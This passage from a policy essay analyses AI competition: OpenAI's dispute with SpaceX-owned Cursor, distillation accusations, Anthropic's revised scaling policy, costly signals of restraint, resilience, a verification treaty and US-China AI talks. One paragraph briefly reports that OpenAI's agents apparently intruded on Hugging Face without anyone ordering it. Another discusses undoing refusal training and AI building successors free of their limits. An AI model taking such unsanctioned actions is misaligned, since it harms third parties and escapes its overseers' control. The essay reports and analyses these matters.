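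OpenAI gave two reasons for distrusting SpaceX. Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk took over Twitter, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI added that it had to make sure customers used Astra, its most capable model, properly. Its contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after Cursor changed owners, so it might have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. Begin faced a similar deadline over Osirak, with far more at stake.

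Musk replied that he "couldn't care less" and called OpenAI's leaders untrustworthy, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). Cursor co-founder Michael Truell was more conciliatory and said the companies were talking. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he also played down the damage, telling users that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic.

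OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, because it sells a competing coding tool called Codex. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analysis by a market-research firm, argues that the decision made access to models a way to compete and strengthened Codex. But it was a weak way to compete, because programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, and within hours Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for its Claude models there. When several companies sell similar models, refusing to supply a customer may mainly help a rival supplier.

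Later events give some support to OpenAI's explanation. It let the November date pass, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement has stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use the models and their outputs, and that Cursor, now called Grok Build, will offer OpenAI's newest models, including Astra. A company that mainly wanted to weaken a competitor would have had little reason to sell it better models. But neither company disclosed the price, and OpenAI may have used the cutoff as a bargaining threat. Clubic relays an unconfirmed suggestion that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public.

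### Accusations of distillation

The agreement covers outputs because a competitor could train its own model on them (distillation). Large AI companies generally forbid customers to build competing models this way. OpenAI did not say in its post how xAI had broken its terms, but *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition* (Hart, 2026) describes the violation as the use of OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI pointed out that xAI's terms are similar to its own.

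Developers can use a rival's outputs to compare models as well as to copy them. In August 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms. OpenAI replied that the whole industry tests competitors' models, partly to compare their safety, and Anthropic said it would still allow such tests. A developer that wants to know whether its model writes better code than Claude needs code from Claude for comparison. It could later train its model on the same code, and Anthropic could not easily tell.

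The disputes with Chinese developers are harder to resolve. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. That September, in the published version of their paper on R1, DeepSeek's researchers replied that they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs. They acknowledged that the web pages in their training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model might have learned from them indirectly. This is plausible because people post such answers widely online, which also makes a resemblance between two models poor evidence of deliberate copying.

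Records of how customers use a model are better evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If those figures are right, the total is far too large for ordinary testing. But Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which is easier to explain innocently. Outsiders cannot check the attribution, because only Anthropic has the records.

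Critics also accused the American companies of hypocrisy, since they had trained their own models on other people's writing without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books. The comparison weakens the companies' moral complaint about copying, but they still have a commercial one, because a leader has less time to earn back what it spent if a follower can copy much of its model cheaply.

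### Safety promises under competition

A company that expects rivals to catch up quickly may be reluctant to pause development for safety's sake. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

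Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes this passage and Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who said that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

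Anthropic's argument against pausing is sound only if a pause would not slow the other developers down. Suppose two companies are equally likely to build the first dangerous system. The careful one would cause a disaster 2 per cent of the time and the careless one 6 per cent, so the overall risk is 4 per cent. If the careful company pauses, the risk rises to 6 per cent. But if the careless company was hurrying only because it had a competitor, it might now take enough care to cut its own risk to 3 per cent, and the pause would have lowered the overall risk. The argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, which is a reason to examine it closely but not to dismiss it.

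*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, argues that the promise was never as firm as people thought, because earlier versions of the policy had warned that the company might give up important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. If so, competition created the conditions under which the company had said it might abandon the promise.

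The new version sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and commits the company to publishing a safety plan and regular risk reports. GovAI considers these publications valuable, although they still rely largely on self-reporting. It thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it will not follow in practice. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would make Anthropic's pessimism about its competitors more accurate.

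### What firms can do that states cannot

OpenAI and SpaceX ended their dispute with a contract, which is close to the enforceable agreement that Fearon says a rising and a declining state lack. If SpaceX breaks the new terms, OpenAI can cancel the agreement or go to court. Companies can therefore rely on each other's promises more than great powers can, even when the companies' leaders distrust each other.

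The law also forbids the most violent means, and an executive who ordered an attack on a competitor's data centre could go to prison. Competition authorities can block purchases. Cunningham and colleagues describe how Thoratec, the only American seller of a certain kind of heart pump, tried in 2009 to buy HeartWare, which was testing its own. The Federal Trade Commission challenged the deal, arguing that HeartWare was the one company likely to end the monopoly. Companies can avoid such scrutiny by keeping a deal below the threshold at which it must be reported, as the cluster of purchases just under that threshold shows.

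Competition law may also make it legally easier for a careful AI company to race its rivals than to agree with them on a pause. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law, because customers usually lose when companies stop competing. AI developers that agreed to slow down could be accused of the same thing unless a government approved the arrangement.

Losing is also less frightening for a firm than for a state, because a company that falls too far behind can sell its computers or become a customer of the winner, and its staff can find other jobs. This is a good reason to expect companies to act less desperately. However, some founders speak as if the future of humanity depended on who wins, and those who believe it have a motive much closer to a government's.

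### Enlisting the government

Companies have most reason to turn to their government when a competitor is in a rival country, because contracts and courts are much less useful against it. OpenAI could threaten to cancel SpaceX's contract, but DeepSeek had no comparable contract to lose, and an American judgment would be hard to enforce in China. OpenAI instead gave information to the congressional committee investigating DeepSeek.

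Lobbying also solves the problem in the last row of the table. Keeping the newcomer out is worth 3 to each of the five incumbents. If a campaign to have the government exclude it cost 5, no incumbent would fund it alone, but each could contribute 1 and gain 2 overall.

A company can use warnings about China against opponents at home as well as Chinese rivals. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI said that DeepSeek was under state control and suggested restrictions on Chinese models that posed security risks. It also argued that American developers would lose to China unless they could train on copyrighted works. That policy would help them mainly against American authors and publishers.

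Nvidia and Anthropic have responded to the AI race in opposite ways, each favoring a policy that would help its own business. Nvidia has argued that selling chips to China, which would increase its sales, keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Anthropic wants strict export controls, which would hold back its competitors. In September 2025, Anthropic also stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, and one of its executives told the Financial Times that this would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The loss suggests that its concern is not purely commercial, though the ban also made its models harder to copy.

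The title of a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors calls technology actors "power brokers" in the AI race. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper to support their statement that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. The term fits the companies' role in the disputes over chips and copying better than the claim that they invented the race. Officials had their own fears about Chinese weapons and surveillance, and companies with conflicting aims competed to advise them on how to respond.

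When a company succeeds in this, its rival loses the usual remedies of a commercial dispute. SpaceX could regain OpenAI's trust, or at least its business, by accepting stricter terms. A Chinese developer that American officials regard as an arm of its government could not do the same, because no promise it made to OpenAI would bind that government.

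## Restraint, resilience and agreements

No court could enforce a promise between the United States and China, but governments can still reduce a rival's motive to act first. A country that leads in AI can try to show that it will not exploit its lead, which weakens the third premise of the argument. A country that fears falling behind can make itself harder to hurt. This weakens the second and fourth premises, because a rival's lead would bring less power and waiting would be less dangerous. Governments can also agree on limits that keep anyone from gaining a large lead, which weakens the second premise, and inspections would weaken the third by making them less dependent on trust.

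### Restraint

Patell and Guest use "restraint" for a strategy in which the United States decides not to threaten the survival of its adversaries, even if it acquires AI that would make this easy. The strategy would not require the United States to slow its AI research. They answer the objection that reassuring an adversary is an undue concession by arguing that the United States would itself benefit from avoiding a preventive war. They add that at times during the Cold War the United States arranged its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning.

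A private assurance costs nothing, so an aggressive government would give one too. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which convey information or change a country's incentives because they cost something. Patell and Guest consider four types:

| Type of cost | When the country pays | Example | Weakness as a sign of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public pledge | The penalty may be small compared with the prize |
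| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | An aggressive country would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive country would pay it too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets something back by keeping its word | Assets that a third party holds | The deposit may be too small |

The examples of the troops and the base come from research on how countries show that they are willing to fight. Such spending is much less useful for showing restraint. An aggressive country has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, since it can exploit its advantage afterwards, so it will gladly spend just as much.

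Patell and Guest describe two problems that powerful AI makes worse. The power shift problem is that a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may mean little to it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. A deposit of $1 trillion would look small to a country whose economy had grown tenfold, and a country that could defeat everyone might take the deposit back. The type shift problem is that intentions change. Elections bring in new leaders, and the same leaders may become more ambitious once domination becomes possible. Even if Chinese leaders knew exactly what an American president wants today, they would not know what a later one will want.

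### A public pledge

Imagine that an American president publicly promises never to use AI to threaten another country's independence. Breaking the promise would cost the United States 10 points in lost trust. Chinese leaders do not know what sort of government will be in office when AI becomes powerful enough to matter, but they consider three possibilities:

| Future American government | Probability | Its gain from dominating China | Without the pledge | With the pledge |
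|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 50% | 100 | Dominates | Dominates |
| Opportunistic | 10% | 5 | Dominates | Holds back |
| Content | 40% | 0 | Holds back | Holds back |

The pledge changes only the opportunistic government's behaviour, so the chance that the United States would exploit an overwhelming lead falls from 60 to 50 per cent.

Suppose that China would lose 100 points if it were dominated and 20 if it launched a preventive attack, and that the attack would certainly work. China does better to attack if it thinks domination is more than 20 per cent likely. If its leaders are sure that the United States is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, they will attack with or without the pledge. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed 100 points to restrain the ambitious government. Patell and Guest doubt that damage to a country's reputation could be that large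 a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that no longer needed others would care less about their opinion.

The result changes if Chinese leaders doubt that AI will give the United States a decisive advantage. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone such an advantage and, if it can, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would get it. The chance of an American advantage is then 35 per cent. Without the pledge, the chance of domination is 60 per cent of that, or 21 per cent, and China attacks. With the pledge, it is half, or 17.5 per cent, and China waits.

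I chose these numbers so that the pledge would tip the balance, and usually such a small change would make no difference.

They show only that a weak promise can matter when the decision is close. Patell and Guest argue more generally that raising an adversary's confidence a little may be enough to keep it from going to war. The promise may not have to last for ever either, because the adversary may expect to catch up later.

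Such doubts are likely to fade as AI improves. In the example, the pledge stops working once Chinese leaders put the chance of an American advantage above 40 per cent. Restraint is therefore easiest to demonstrate while the danger seems remote. Continuing talks could help by showing whether American aims were changing, but Patell and Guest warn that a government may learn too late that its assurances have failed.

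### Removing the option

A government could go further and make it impossible for its AI to help subjugate anyone. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. Developers might build systems that lack the dangerous abilities, or that have them but refuse to use them, even when their own government orders it.

Developers could take the modest step of writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. This would signal restraint even if engineers could easily reverse it. In its 2026 strategy, by contrast, the Pentagon demands models free of company policies that restrict lawful military use.

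A real guarantee would be much harder to provide. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's underlying files can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A harmless-looking research system might invent something that armies could use without further help from AI. It might also help to build a successor without the same limits. Engineers could try to make each system pass its limits on to the next, but people might then be unable to correct a mistake in those limits.

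Rivals would also have to believe that the systems they know about are safe and that there are no others. To be confident that there are no others, they would probably have to track large amounts of computing power inside the United States. A guarantee this strong would need much the same inspections as a treaty. Patell and Guest expect no single measure to be enough, but think several together might be.

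### Resilience

A country can also reduce its fear of a rival's AI without the rival's help. Frelinger and Mueller proposed this for the United States in April 2026, in a strategy they call "AGI Rideout". In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces evolve. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it.

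In the model of preventive war, a country did better to attack if its chance of winning was about to fall sharply, but to wait if the fall was small. Backup command systems, quickly repaired software and troops trained to fight without networks could keep a rival's breakthrough from causing a sharp fall, which would weaken the case for attacking even if the rival promised nothing.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr similarly proposes dispersing, concealing and defending AI facilities, protecting critical infrastructure and preparing society to keep working during disruption. He compares the result to the certainty of nuclear retaliation, because an attacker could not expect to escape the consequences. In his view, threats to sabotage AI projects reverse the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first and escape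 retaliation.

Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that nobody gains an absolute advantage at any one moment. This would give defenders time to adapt. If the change is sudden instead, defences against specific threats might be obsolete before anyone finished them. General precautions would hold up better. For example, a hospital with its own generator and paper records can keep treating patients after a cyberattack that nobody foresaw.

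Resilience costs money even if no attack comes. An AI developer that needs ten data centres and wants to stay on schedule after losing three must build 13. This raises its costs by about 30 per cent, although the spare centres could do other work in the meantime. Private owners may also spend too little on resilience. A water company, for example, pays the whole cost of better security, while much of the benefit goes to its customers and the country. A government would probably have to subsidise the work or require it by law.

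Defences can also alarm a rival. American missile defences helped persuade Russia to develop a new nuclear weapon. In RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, Chinese repairs to ordinary software led some of the American players to favour sabotage. Protecting AI projects is especially likely to alarm a rival, because it removes the rival's last means of stopping them. A rival that expected a data centre to be out of reach within two years might attack it before then. Hospital generators are much less provocative, since they don't help their owner start a war.

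Mazarr would combine resilience with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI projects. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and sees the commitments as a basis for further steps. He also wants the United States to keep investing so that it does not fall decisively behind, but Chinese leaders could easily mistake that investment for racing. Hiding data centres also makes it harder to reassure a rival, because a government that does so cannot easily prove that it has no secret ones.

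### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement to limit AI would need ways of checking where advanced chips are, what they are doing and whether researchers are finding ways to do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cover all three in MIRI's draft treaty. Their main terms are:

- **Training runs.** The treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are free of both.
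- **Chips.** Member countries find existing AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- **Data centres.** Inspectors at first have continuous physical access, to check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later take over some of this work.
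- **Research.** Members restrict work that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make cheating easier. Interviews and whistleblowers help to reveal violations.

The limit on chips supports the limits on training. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. But 1,000 hidden chips, costing roughly $31 million, could reach the upper threshold in 12 days. Intelligence agencies would therefore have to find fairly small facilities, not just the giant data centres visible from space. Scher and colleagues propose that they combine sales records, electricity use, inspections and reports from insiders.

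A run that just breaks the limit would not produce superintelligence. Nobody knows how much computation would be dangerous, so Scher and colleagues prefer to set the limit too low. A run 100 times larger would take the same 1,000 chips more than three years. Better algorithms could shorten that time, and the limits on research are the hardest part of the treaty to verify. A few people can develop an idea without unusual equipment.

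### The temptation to cheat

Suppose inspectors have an even chance of discovering a secret project in any given year. A three-year project would escape them 12.5 per cent of the time, and a six-month project 71 per cent. If a country gains 100 points from success and loses 50 if caught, it gains on average from cheating when the chance of escape is above one in three. It would then attempt the short project but not the long one. Keeping chips scarce can therefore deter cheating as effectively as better inspections, because it makes secret projects slower.

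A very large prize undermines an agreement just as it undermines a pledge. If success were worth 1,000 points, even a 5 per cent chance of escape would make cheating worthwhile, and the three-year project would become attractive too. The cheater might also become too powerful for anyone to punish.

This calculation assumes that a government that cheated could control what it built. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably kill everyone, including its makers. A government that agreed would have little reason to cheat, so the treaty is much more plausible among governments that share this fear. Similarly, in the models of an arms race, a large enough risk of disaster made cooperation possible. A government that considered the fear exaggerated would need far stricter inspections to keep it from cheating.

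Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would lose some benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Industry and financial markets would suffer. The controls could also create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though Scher and colleagues think the present course creates more. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and they propose stages for building up to it.

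### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have begun with much smaller steps. According to a Fudan University account, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Talks resumed under President Trump in September 2026, led by He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the countries' first AI dialogue within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the governments then agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI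 incidents and to meet again by November. The Americans call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could help each country recognise dangerous abilities without revealing how to build them, but would not show whether the other country had a secret model.

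The warning channel could make it easier to explain an intrusion that nobody ordered. But a government can pass on a warning only once it knows what has happened, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. A government could also use the channel to give a false excuse. A warning would be more believable if it arrived before the victim noticed the intrusion, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would usually prefer to keep quiet. Two days before the leaders' next meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

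Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account was vaguer, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua on the need to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news site Centrum.cz, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. The difference matters because a person who approves a whole campaign in advance may have little control over how it unfolds.

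A precise and verified rule could reduce the risk that a machine starts or escalates a war by mistake, but human leaders could still choose to launch a preventive attack. The understanding does not reassure them about a rival's future strength.

Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. After the summit Trump spoke of joint guardrails but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. A commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims. It also criticises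 China for not publishing a clear agenda of its own.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026), in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that the two sides had confirmed another session for 27 November. It is unclear whether the session took place. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Shared minimum standards would be far easier to agree on than a halt and might reduce each side's fear that caution would put it at a disadvantage.

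### Calls to slow down

Some American developers have asked for a slower pace. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed about pacing and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's view.

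Evaluators could tell the public more about what companies are building, but evaluators chosen by American companies would do little to reassure Chinese leaders. If companies coordinated how fast they develop AI, that would affect rivals more directly, but it would be harder to arrange, partly because competition law discourages companies from agreeing to hold back products. Critics may also suspect a commercial motive, since a slowdown that bound newcomers too could protect today's leading companies.

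Alexandr Wang, who helped write the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published a warning on 22 November. According to VOA, he finds it "hard to imagine" that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He urged researchers to leave the default path, but the passages VOA quotes do not endorse a halt. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

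The opposition includes people with more power over policy. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and had pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns. At the Shenzhen summit Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he said it needed watching. According to Frudd, Trump later said he was open to reasonable rules, but not to ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay at the frontier because they provided the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

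Bessent's argument is stronger against a halt than against a slower pace. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If American developers instead worked at 80 per cent of their present pace while Chinese developers kept theirs, a six-month lead would last two and a half years. It might last longer, because developers that learn partly by copying American models would have less to copy.
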